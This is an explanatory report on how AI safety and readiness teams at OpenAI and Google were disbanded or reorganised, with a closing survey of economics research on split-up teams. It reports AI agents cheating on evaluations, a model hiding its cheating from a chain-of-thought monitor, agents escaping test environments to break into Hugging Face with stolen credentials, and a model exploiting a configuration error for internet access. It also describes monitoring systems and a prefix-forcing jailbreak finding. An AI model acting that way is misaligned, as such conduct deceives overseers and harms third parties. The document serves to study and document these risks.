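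This suggests that agents can already take over much of the trial and error once someone has built good tests. But they may depend heavily on earlier research. Almost all their methods for sycophancy used the same published technique, training a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. When the researchers removed the initial literature review in one run, the result fell from 29 to 21 percent.

The methods also had side effects. The researchers rejected any that clearly harmed a model's general abilities, but their test of how well models follow instructions could miss a drop of more than ten points. Scores on that test fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The researchers also found that agents still tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 cases, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a lucky score.

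They had more success with a commercial model than Wen and colleagues had. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Anthropic reports that the resulting model closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72 percent for the version it released. The winning solution used only about 2,400 examples. This is the closest published test of the 2023 hope that one model could align a stronger successor, although the difference in ability was small and the score measures only the ten faults.

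### Tasks that are hard to judge

Both studies used problems that a computer could score. The 2023 plan was mainly concerned with problems that a computer could not score, including much of alignment research itself. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike wrote that his group at Anthropic had spent a good part of 2025 on "hard fuzzy tasks", whose answers nobody can reliably grade, and had made little progress. He did not know why, but his best guess was that the fuzzy tasks they had labels for did not benefit from careful reasoning, so methods that help a model reason could not improve the results.

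Still, he was more optimistic about alignment than ever. Anthropic's newer models had behaved much better in automated audits, and Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code. He argued that the team only had to build a model that was as good as its members at alignment research and that they could trust more than themselves. People could read and understand that model's work, and the model could then take on the harder problem of aligning a superintelligence.

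One reader replied that science corrects itself because different people make different mistakes, whereas thousands of copies of one model may share the same blind spots. They added that such errors would be hard to find because every stage of research involves small judgments, from how to organise code to which results to plot, and nobody could check them all. The April study partly supports this worry, because its agents settled on similar ideas. Giving them different starting directions helped, but that would not necessarily remove a mistake that every copy tended to make.

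### What stayed at OpenAI

Soon after the break-up, OpenAI published two more papers from the team's agenda, besides the one on sparse autoencoders. One of them, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., June 2024), described a model trained to criticise computer code. To create training examples, people inserted bugs into code and wrote down what was wrong. On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred the model's criticisms to those of paid human experts 63 percent of the time. The model also reported some bugs that did not exist, but did so less often when it worked with a person. It was a practical form of scalable oversight because it helped people check work they might otherwise have approved.

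In July, Kirchner and colleagues published *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They found that training a model only to get the right answers to school mathematics problems made its solutions harder for people to check. So they trained it against a smaller model, the verifier, which had to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Sometimes they rewarded the large model for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and sometimes for incorrect ones that it accepted. Over several rounds the verifier became harder to fool, and people with little time judged the honest solutions more accurately.

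Leike was an author of both papers but had already left. According to Goldman, Kirchner and Yuri Burda, another author of the July paper, had left by late August. Like the autoencoder paper, both papers mainly show that OpenAI let people finish their work.

People who stayed at OpenAI continued to work on some of the team's questions. Bowen Baker and Leo Gao, who had both worked on the weak-to-strong paper, co-wrote *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, published in March 2025. It tested whether a weaker model, GPT-4o, could supervise a more capable one that sometimes cheated on programming tasks. GPT-4o caught far more cheating when it read the stronger model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, than when it saw only the model's actions. But when the researchers penalised the stronger model for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it, and GPT-4o could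 no longer catch the cheating by reading its reasoning.

In December 2025, OpenAI's alignment researchers started a blog for shorter and more frequent reports. One of its first posts described an AI system for reviewing code, a practical use of the earlier work on critics. The blog made individual projects easier to follow at a time when Arb Research could find no public alignment agenda at the company. It is harder to tell from the posts which questions OpenAI would prioritize if computing power ran short.

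By 2026 much of the work concerned monitorability, or how easily people and other models can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning. Korbak and colleagues wrote in a letter that monitorability was getting worse in the most advanced models, and that Korbak had been looking for the cause of a drop in OpenAI's Astra models. They also mentioned alignment evaluations, research into what causes misalignment, and a programme of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. These projects have much in common with the 2023 plan's search for bad behaviour, but they do less to explain how to train a system on work that people cannot judge.

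The Next Web describes the Mission Alignment team, which OpenAI disbanded in February 2026, as Superalignment's successor. In July, the company merged its safety and research work.

### Grants to outsiders

The Superalignment team had also funded research outside the company. In December 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for universities, non-profits and individual researchers, with support from Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Applications closed in February 2024, three months before the team disbanded.

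Some of the research appeared after the team disbanded. Xiangyu Qi and Ashwinee Panda, who had one of these grants, wrote *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) with colleagues. The paper found that safety training mainly changes the first few words of a model's answer, so anyone who can force the model to begin with a friendly phrase may get a harmful reply. The finding is useful, but it concerns the safety of current models more than the supervision of superhuman ones.

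The grants let outside researchers keep working whether or not the team survived. But there was only one round, and nobody at OpenAI was responsible for running another. In February 2026 the company promised $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund run by the British government's AI Security Institute. A reorganisation at OpenAI is less likely to disrupt such a fund, but OpenAI also has less control over whether the fund supports research on the questions the company has dropped.

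### The dismissals of October 2026

Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni all joined OpenAI after the Superalignment team disbanded. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation into a July 2026 incident in which a group of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into servers at Hugging Face, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside organisation OpenAI had asked to examine the incident.

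News of their dismissals broke on October 1. OpenAI cited a breach of trust and denied that safety concerns were involved. It also told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several clear violations. It did not specify the violations or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

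The three gave separate explanations for their dismissals. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that it dismissed him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company had cited her access to an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so. According to their letter, she once opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. He said he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He also said he believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

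The researchers also denied leaking information to The Information about a new model design that is harder to monitor. They wrote that the article had harmed their own efforts to limit such designs. OpenAI has not published its evidence, and the researchers could describe only the accusations they had heard. They may have broken a rule, and the rules may also have been unclear, since they say the company was still writing its policies during the investigation.

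The effect on current work probably differs by project. METR had published its detailed report in late August, before the dismissals could stop it. OpenAI can assign someone else to safety cases, which other staff also worked on. Work on monitorability may have suffered more, because the company lost one researcher who was tracing the drop in monitorability in its own models and another who was negotiating with competitors. Balesni's successor would have to rebuild his contacts at other companies, and people there may be more cautious about talking.

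The dismissed employees who wrote the letter feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to stop working with METR or to give outside auditors less access. OpenAI has not abandoned outside assessment, as the embedded assessments it announced in November show. The fear they described among their former colleagues is harder to confirm or rule out, because a researcher who decides not to call METR leaves no record.

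### Questions without a clear owner

Researchers at Anthropic are still working on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research, and both companies study interpretability and search for bad behaviour. Judging by what they have published, these parts of the 2023 plan have no clear owner:

- How does supervision generalize in the largest models? The Superalignment team used GPT-4. Wen and colleagues developed their methods on much smaller models, and the one they tried on a commercial model made no significant difference.
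- Would the whole process catch a dangerous automated researcher? Many groups test individual methods on deliberately misaligned models, but no team has publicly taken responsibility for testing every stage together.
- What happens after the first automated researcher? Leike's approach leaves the alignment of superintelligence to that system, so no human team has to answer the question yet.
- What evidence would show that the problem is solved? OpenAI said in 2023 that it would have to convince other specialists. It has not named anyone to judge this by July 2027.
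- Who keeps count of the 20 percent? OpenAI says it is honouring the pledge, but outsiders would need to know how much computing power it had in July 2023 and which projects it counts as safety.

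## Readiness and risk-assessment teams at OpenAI and Google, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's Superalignment team tried to invent methods for controlling future AI systems. Other groups at OpenAI and Google advised on whether their company was ready for such systems, or tested whether a particular model was too dangerous to release. Groups like these publish little, and their influence depends mostly on their mandate. OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team in October 2024 and its Mission Alignment team in early 2026. In summer 2026 it divided the Preparedness team's work among specialists, though it denies disbanding the team. Google kept its risk-assessment team together but moved it out of the division that builds the models.

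### AGI Readiness

Miles Brundage's AGI Readiness team studied what OpenAI and the rest of society should do to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Brundage had been at the company for more than six years. According to *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024), he had once worked on methods for testing AI safety and on the governance of current systems. OpenAI then hired senior policy staff, several of them from government, and his job narrowed to AGI.

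In October 2024 Brundage announced that he was leaving and that OpenAI was disbanding the team. He wrote that the company had placed growing restrictions on what he could publish. He also thought that people dismissed the industry's warnings about AI as hype, and that he would be more convincing at a non-profit. Meyer speculated that Brundage might have finally decided to leave because he lost his economists to another manager, but Brundage did not mention this as a reason.

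Brundage's departure was friendlier than Jan Leike's. Sam Altman commented on a draft of the announcement, and Brundage encouraged people to keep joining OpenAI as long as they took their influence on its culture seriously. But he also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading AI company was ready for AGI, and that he did not expect OpenAI's leaders to dispute this. If he was right, OpenAI disbanded the team while the question of how to prepare for AGI was still open.

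The economists moved under Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist, so their research had an obvious place in the company. Brundage said the other staff would join various teams but did not specify which. At least one researcher who had worked closely with him left soon afterwards. This researcher had studied tests for dangerous capabilities, the possibility of AI sentience, and rules for AI agents, and told colleagues there no longer seemed to be a place for that kind of work at the company.

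Brundage planned to continue much of the agenda outside OpenAI, including work on forecasting AI progress, regulating the most advanced models, and AI's economic effects. OpenAI offered him money, computing credits and early access to its models. When he left, he had not decided whether to accept, because it might make him less independent or appear to. He later founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit that promotes independent audits of AI companies.

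Most of these subjects are easier to study when no employer has to approve publication. OpenAI's own readiness is harder to study from outside, because it depends on unreleased models, security arrangements and plans that only insiders see. Early access would have given Brundage some of that information, but OpenAI could have withdrawn that access. The agenda therefore split up. The economics work stayed at OpenAI, Brundage took the public policy work with him, and nobody obviously inherited the job of telling OpenAI's leaders how prepared they were.

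### Mission Alignment

A month before Brundage left, Altman announced a new Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that the company had recently moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made Achiam its "chief futurist".

TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls the team Superalignment's successor, which suggests that it did technical research, while Platformer reports that OpenAI created it to promote the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

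Platformer's description is more convincing. "Alignment" in the team's name seems to refer to keeping the company in line with its mission, and chief futurist would be an odd next job for the head of a technical laboratory. OpenAI also had separate alignment researchers, who had started their own blog two months before the closure was reported. OpenAI therefore probably lost little technical alignment research, and counting the closure as a second Superalignment would exaggerate the loss.

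It is hard to tell what else was lost, because a team that promotes a mission does much of its work in conversations with colleagues, which leave no papers for outsiders to read. Achiam did not stay long in his new position either, and had left OpenAI by August, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*.

### How the Preparedness Framework works

In a statement for Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, OpenAI announced that it was setting up a dedicated team, Preparedness, to research and monitor catastrophic risks from its models. It published the first Preparedness Framework in December 2023. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, by thezvi, quotes a promise that the team would explore the limits of what the models could do, run evaluations and write reports on them.

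The framework lists kinds of capability that could lead to catastrophe and sets thresholds for each. The first version covered cybersecurity, persuasion, models acting autonomously, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to Obsolete, a newsletter by a freelance journalist. The second version, from April 2025, focuses on biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up the development of better AI.

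The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. It bars OpenAI from releasing a model that reaches High until safeguards "sufficiently" reduce the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical also needs such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about) of every level of severity in many well-protected, important systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

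OpenAI staff write one report on whether a model has crossed a threshold and another on whether its safeguards work. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reviews both and recommends what to do. The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

The Preparedness team supplied much of the evidence on whether a model was too dangerous, but the framework left the final decision to executives. The Next Web therefore overstated the team's authority when it claimed the team owned that decision. The team's influence depended on good tests and on leaders who would find it awkward to ignore the results.

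### Three heads in three years

The team lost its first two leaders in less than a year. In July 2024 OpenAI moved the first, Aleksander Mądry, to research on AI reasoning and did not publicly announce the change. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any real power. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in the spring of 2025 and described himself as an "intern" on a team that builds healthcare applications.

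An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work, including those responsible for evaluations and for safeguards. The company had put all governance decisions under the Safety Advisory Group, whose chair would change every year. The first chair under this system was Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years. The published framework did not name the group's members.

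OpenAI had therefore dispersed much of the work more than a year before the August 2026 dispute. It partly reversed course in February 2026 by hiring Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run Preparedness, but he held the job for only about five months.

The team's record was mixed even while it had a leader. In April 2025 OpenAI promised to keep publishing its Preparedness findings with every frontier release, and listed six releases where it had. One of the six, a research tool called deep research, had come out weeks before its safety report. The same week as the promise, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a report, saying it was not a frontier model. The Financial Times had also reported that OpenAI was cutting the time for safety tests from months to days. OpenAI replied that its practices were still rigorous.

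The revised framework also dropped a promise to test versions of a model given extra training in a risky subject such as bioengineering. The change matters because someone who steals a model, or has permission to retrain it, could add such skills. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was glad to see an update but accused the company of quietly reducing its commitments. A comparison with 2026 therefore should not assume that a dedicated team had tested everything thoroughly and published all the results.

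### Safety and research merge in July 2026

Johannes Heidecke, who oversaw OpenAI's safety systems, left in July 2026. His responsibilities had included alignment and the Preparedness evaluations. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems.

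Chen argued in a memo, which TNW quotes from Wired, that safety work should be part of developing new models. It would then have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Critics answered that safety staff who report to the head of research are less able to delay a launch.

Both effects are plausible. A tester who joins a project early can ask for a safer design before engineers have spent months on a different one. But if the tester later objects to the launch, the objection goes to an executive who is also responsible for delivering the research. The Safety Advisory Group gives testers a second way to reach senior leadership, though its usefulness depends on who belongs to it. Agarwal, its former chair, also left OpenAI in July, according to Axios.

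Axios cited another Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were going through a messy reorganisation. But one of Axios' sources described the wider run of executive departures that summer as a long-overdue removal of underperforming leaders.

### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

The Financial Times reported that the Preparedness team ended in late July. In its denial, OpenAI described nearly the same division of the work by subject, and The Next Web found no sign that anyone had lost a job. Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI to study what might happen if AI systems began to improve themselves. The subject leaders report to Jain, whom OpenAI now called its head of safety.

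The Financial Times and OpenAI disagree about whether a Preparedness team still exists, and the newspaper has not withdrawn its report. OpenAI and its critics also disagree about the motive for the changes. OpenAI described them as streamlining. At the time, it was preparing to go public and Altman was telling staff to drop "side quests". Leike told the newspaper that OpenAI was neglecting safety for the sake of products.

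OpenAI's denial did not name a new head of Preparedness. Unless the company has appointed one, the arrangement is closer to a set of specialists than to the team Scandinaro ran. The same people could still be doing the same tests and calling themselves the Preparedness team, so the denial may be sincere.

The change matters most for risks that span more than one specialty. Suppose one specialist finds that a model can break out of a test environment, and another finds that it can do much of the work of training its successor. Each result is worrying, but together they raise the harder question of whether the model could secretly influence that successor. The head of Preparedness used to be the obvious person to raise this question. Jain can raise it too, but she is also responsible for the rest of the company's safety work.

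### A dangerous model a week later

The new arrangement soon faced a serious test when OpenAI announced on August 7 that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had Critical cyber abilities. No earlier OpenAI model had gone above High in that category. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of evaluations, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework required OpenAI to slow development until the right safeguards were in place.

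This is good evidence that the procedure survived the reorganisation. Staff ran the tests, someone told the leadership about an expensive problem, and the company acted within a day. It is weaker evidence that the new structure works well, because the staff had probably designed the tests, and learned to interpret them, under the old one. The Next Web also noted that OpenAI had not said who made the decision.

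On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a second slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, mainly because OpenAI's own agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. It also paused its largest planned training run and resumed it on August 28.

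Astra took no part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical, so the framework's special rule on safeguards during development did not apply to the models that took part. The company monitored its research environments, but it concentrated on the uses it thought riskiest and did not cover every run in which a model could use tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, judging by later tests, the safeguards on the company's released products would have prevented the attack.

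OpenAI had protected the public version of its models better than the version in its own laboratory. The framework rated what a model could do and focused mainly on release, but the harm came from what models did during testing. OpenAI has since said that it needs an approach that goes beyond the current framework. The Preparedness team still existed when the attack took place, so breaking it up cannot have caused the failure, and keeping it would not have guaranteed that someone spotted the next gap in the framework.

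### New safeguards and new tests

OpenAI's new monitoring system uses small detectors to examine a model's internal activity as it produces each token, which is a word or piece of a word. Anything suspicious goes to larger automated investigators, which read the model's reasoning and check what it did with its tools. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams then have another 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

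The last rule gives safety staff a clearer mandate than many of the ethics teams had. Work stops unless someone can explain the alert away, so safety staff do not have to persuade a product manager that it matters. Monitoring also takes substantial computing power, which OpenAI estimated at roughly 20 percent on top of what the monitored model uses to produce its output.

On September 1 OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached Critical. It described the tests in some detail:

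- Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks.
- Astra might have seen those flaws in its training data, so the company built a second test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Makers had disclosed them only between June and August. Astra succeeded far more often than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had known about.
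- Experts had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system. It combined several unknown flaws to take control of a computer when the browser opened a file.

OpenAI also tested how the models behaved. It took the hardest tasks from the exercise that had led to the Hugging Face attack and added decoys, or "honeypots", which a model could attack to cheat. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the decoys in 56 percent of trials, while Astra never did. In a separate set of attempts to trick the models into helping with forbidden cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent and Sol 59 percent.

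The honeypot result is encouraging, but a capable model may recognise a test that resembles a famous incident and behave well for that reason. OpenAI also designed, ran and reported the tests itself. It concluded that the safeguards were strong enough and, according to Fortune (2026), had begun releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra by early September. That was about four weeks after the first warning. Whether this delay was long enough depends on how far one trusts OpenAI's judgment of its own safeguards.

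### Safety cases and reviews

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argues that companies should have to document their safety measures before continuing any large run of reinforcement learning. Ideally the documents would amount to safety cases, like those that aircraft makers and nuclear operators prepare. OpenAI called this an aspiration and admitted that safety cases would be harder to make for AI models, because their new abilities are hard to foresee.

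With a safety case, developers have to show that a run is safe enough before it goes ahead. Under the 2025 framework's threshold test, evaluators instead looked for evidence that a model had become dangerous, and the strictest rules applied once they found it or could not rule it out. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating rules and investigations of incidents in which a model misbehaved.

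OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable models for another reason when it published the guidelines. On September 20, monitors had caught a research model using a configuration error to get limited internet access. The pause, which also covered evaluation, lasted until October 1, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, a summary of a document OpenAI released on November 18.

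That document, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, divides a model's life into three stages, which are research, use by employees and public release. A model and its safeguards have to pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI said it had held back several models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its standards. Employees can flag incidents they think the public should hear about, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements over disclosure.

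The Next Web had suggested judging the reorganisation by whether OpenAI announced its next pause or somebody else discovered it. By that test, OpenAI's disclosure of the September pause counts in its favour. A stricter test would be whether leaders ever refused a pause that safety staff had recommended, but OpenAI's announcements are unlikely to reveal that.

The embedded assessors that OpenAI announced in November (Goodfire, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce) may help. The published rules cover how they can settle disputes, talk to employees, disclose conflicts of interest and publish their findings. The assessors have some of an internal team's access, and their careers do not depend on OpenAI in the same way, but OpenAI decides whether to renew the arrangement.

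OpenAI also continued to rate models under its Preparedness Framework. In November, according to EconoTimes, it rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement and kept it at Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. A single Preparedness team would have been well placed to consider these risks together.

By late 2026, OpenAI was monitoring more of its research and publishing more about its safeguards than it had in April 2025. The reorganisation probably accounts for only a little of this change. The attack on Hugging Face would have forced changes under any structure, and OpenAI was also under pressure from regulators and courts. In November, California sued it over at least 80 incidents in which its agents had escaped from test environments.

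New laws give OpenAI's Preparedness Framework some protection. In May 2026 the company's *Frontier Governance Framework* explained how its practices meet California's AI transparency law and the European Union's code of practice, and stated that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of those practices. A company that tells regulators it follows a procedure cannot easily drop it, but it can still decide which staff carry it out, how many there are and whom they report to.

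### Google moves its risk team to global affairs

In early September 2026, Google planned to transfer its AI responsibility team, about 90 people, from Google DeepMind to global affairs, the department in charge of lobbying and public policy. The team tests whether Google's Gemini models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also studies how people use chatbots and how chatbots affect them psychologically.

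Employees objected before the move, telling managers that they would be less independent and would see less of what the Gemini teams were building, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report. Some had asked to join research groups instead. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) adds that staff feared they would be less able to spot cybersecurity threats in new models.

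Google said it wanted to bring its safety and responsibility teams together to give them more influence over models and products. Helen King, the DeepMind vice-president who leads the team, said its work would not change. The team would keep its access to DeepMind, computing power and staff numbers, and would continue to publish research, according to *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a Russian news report based on one in Quartz.

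If Google keeps these promises, the team will have lost much less than Preparedness did. It still has a leader, colleagues who work together and its own resources. The Pittsburgh mine safety laboratory also survived a change of owner, but its new owner was a research institute. Global affairs represents Google to governments, and a finding that Gemini could help a terrorist would make that job harder. A manager there could weaken the finding without suppressing it, by asking for a milder summary or a delay until after a vote on a bill.

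Testers' physical and social distance from developers also matters, because they often learn about a new feature when someone mentions it over lunch or invites them to an early meeting. Even though King can guarantee access to a model, an engineer in another department may forget to tell her staff that it has changed.

Google itself had made this argument in April 2024, when *Building for our AI future* announced that the company was moving its research division's Responsible AI teams into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". The 2026 transfer reverses that reasoning less than two and a half years later, though it may not involve all the same people. Google has not explained why being close to the developers has become less important.

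Google had previously housed a similar group in global affairs, the Responsible Innovation team, which reviewed AI projects for ethical problems. In early 2024 the team lost its leader and Google restructured it, according to OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. A spokesperson said the team's work would continue in a stronger form but gave no details. This gives the staff of 2026 a reason to want more than a general assurance, though one case does not show that global affairs is a bad place to put such teams.

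The transfer came soon after Google changed its AI leadership. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that the company wanted to move faster, and that some DeepMind employees thought their once-independent unit was losing still more autonomy. Any later change in Google's risk assessments could therefore have several causes.

King's promises are at least specific enough to check. Outsiders can see whether the team still publishes research that is awkward for Google, and whether Gemini's safety reports still describe its tests in detail. Google's staff can more easily see whether testers get new models as early as they used to. By December 2026 the team had been in global affairs for only about three months, too short a time for the move to have much visible effect on its publications.

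## What studies of many broken-up research teams have measured

A handful of cases cannot show what usually happens when a research team breaks up. Economists have looked for patterns in the records of thousands of scientists and inventors. They found that people produce less for years after losing a close collaborator, and that research recovers more easily from losing buildings than from losing scientists. A field can also gain when its most eminent researcher dies, because newcomers enter it.

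### Why well-known cases can mislead

When a research agenda disappears, little evidence of it remains. For example, few people outside nuclear engineering would know that Oak Ridge's molten-salt team had existed if nobody had revived its research.

Suppose companies disband 100 safety teams and 20 of their agendas survive. A historian might hear of 15 of the surviving agendas, because former team members still publish and talk about where the work began, but of only 8 of the 80 that ended. The survival rate would then appear to be 65 percent (15 of 23 cases), when the true rate is 20 percent.

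News coverage can bias a collection the other way. Reporters are more likely to write about a break-up if well-known people resign in protest, and the organisation may have lost most in those cases. Few people hear about a team that finished its work and dissolved by agreement. Famous researchers also get more job offers, so their agendas are more likely to continue elsewhere.

Large studies reduce the problem by starting from a list, such as every holder of a certain kind of grant, and following everyone on it, but researchers still have to decide whom to list. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, chose eminent life scientists partly because their careers are easier to trace. These scientists leave a large body of work and colleagues who want to preserve their legacy. The economists expected the deaths of more ordinary scientists to have smaller effects.

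### Losing a collaborator

Azoulay and his co-authors studied 112 eminent scientists who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger. They matched the scientists' collaborators, who held posts at American medical schools, with similar researchers whose own eminent co-author was still alive. They then compared how the two groups' output changed, a method economists call difference-in-differences. If the bereaved group went from ten papers a year to nine while the other group went from ten to eleven, the estimated effect of the death would be a loss of two papers a year.

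After a scientist died, their collaborators' output fell by 5 to 8 percent, counting papers in widely cited journals more heavily, and did not recover. The fall became clear only after three or four years. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that collaborators took that long to use up the scientist's last ideas, and that many did not feel the loss until they next applied for a grant.

The collaborators who had worked on subjects most similar to their eminent colleague's lost the most, about 12 percent. Those whose colleague had recently sat on a grant panel, or had close contacts on one, did no worse than the rest. This suggests that the field had lost a source of ideas and that losing a powerful friend was not the main harm, although the study could not rule out other kinds of influence, such as influence over journal editors.

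Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, studied more ordinary careers. They combined patent and tax records for American inventors from 1996 to 2012 and found 4,714 who had died at 60 or younger. They matched each with a living inventor of the same age who had the same number of patent applications. This gave them 14,150 people who had lost a co-inventor and 13,350 who had not.

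Eight years after the death, the surviving co-inventors earned 4 percent less than they otherwise would have. Their patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, were down 15 percent. The fall averaged about 9 percent over all the years after the death.

Most of the loss came from joint work. When Jaravel and colleagues left out patents that the survivor had shared with the dead inventor, the fall was only about 3 percent. Inventors at the same firm who had never shared a patent with the dead inventor patented slightly more, possibly because they now had a better chance of promotion or more of the firm's resources.

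The fall was larger for pairs who had worked together longer or shared more of their patents. Jaravel and colleagues found that this pattern fitted better with people gradually learning how to work together than with some pairs suiting each other from the start. An inventor who loses such a partner has to start learning again with someone else.

The two studies disagree about whether closer collaborators lose more. Azoulay and colleagues found that frequent and recent collaborators of an eminent scientist did not do significantly worse than occasional ones. Jaravel and colleagues suggest that the benefit of knowing a star may not depend much on how often people work with them. A scientist can build on a star's ideas for years after writing one paper with them, whereas two ordinary inventors gain from practice at working together. A safety team that disbands after its leader resigns can lose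 both the leader's ideas and its members' practice at working together.

Bankruptcies resemble disbanding more closely, because they can break up a whole team while its members are all alive and looking for work. *Teams and Bankruptcy* found modest productivity losses among inventors who had relied heavily on teamwork, and better results when they moved to a new employer together. The Pittsburgh mine researchers and the differential privacy specialists at Google also did well after moving in groups.

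### An example with ten people

A hypothetical team of ten researchers illustrates what these percentages could mean. Each researcher produces 10 citation-weighted units of work a year, for a total of 100. Their leader then leaves and stops doing research altogether, and the team does not replace her. This example assumes that the other nine had each worked with her about as closely as the average pair of inventors in Jaravel's study, and that the patent result also holds for their kind of research.

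Eight years later, each of the nine produces 8.5 units, 15 percent less than they otherwise would have. The team's total is 9 × 8.5 = 76.5 units. The team has lost the leader's 10 units and another 13.5 from the people who stayed, so the indirect loss is larger than the direct one. If only four of the nine had worked with her directly, and the other five carried on as before, the total would be 84.

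When a company disbands the whole team, each person may lose nine collaborators at once. The drop in output is almost certainly smaller than nine successive losses of 15 percent, which would leave each person producing 23 percent of what they did before (0.85⁹). Nobody can work closely with nine people at the same time, and separated researchers find new partners. The modest losses in the bankruptcy study also suggest a much smaller effect.

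Even a correct figure for output would not show what happened to the agenda. Suppose all ten researchers get new jobs in the same company, and each one's output falls from 10 units a year to 9.1. The measured fall would be 9 percent, but if none of the new work concerns the team's old questions, the agenda has ended.

### When newcomers enter the field

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested whether a field shrinks when it loses a leading scientist. They studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active in research. They started from the papers that each scientist had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life, then used a search tool to find other articles on the same subject by any author. For a 1998 paper on how yeast forms spores, for example, the tool found 72. They treated each set of articles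 as a small subfield and compared 3,076 subfields that had lost a leading scientist with 31,142 that had not.

Former collaborators published 20.7 percent less in the subfield after the death, while everyone else published 8.6 percent more. The collaborators had written only about 11 percent of the subfield's articles before the death. In a subfield with 100 articles a year, their output would fall from 11 articles to about 9, and everyone else's would rise from 89 to about 97. The total would increase slightly, but the study's estimate of the total was too imprecise to confirm this.

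The extra articles were unusually likely to be highly cited. Most of their authors had done little or no work in the subfield before, so they were not the dead scientist's old rivals. The articles addressed the subfield's central topics but drew mainly on research from outside it and seldom cited the dead scientist.

Very few of the 452 scientists could have blocked newcomers' grants or papers. In the five years before they died, only three sat on the panels that judge grant applications at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge someone so eminent. Fewer newcomers entered a field if the dead scientist's close collaborators had influence over grants or journals. Newcomers also seemed to avoid subfields in which everyone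 already worked together, but the differences were not statistically significant.

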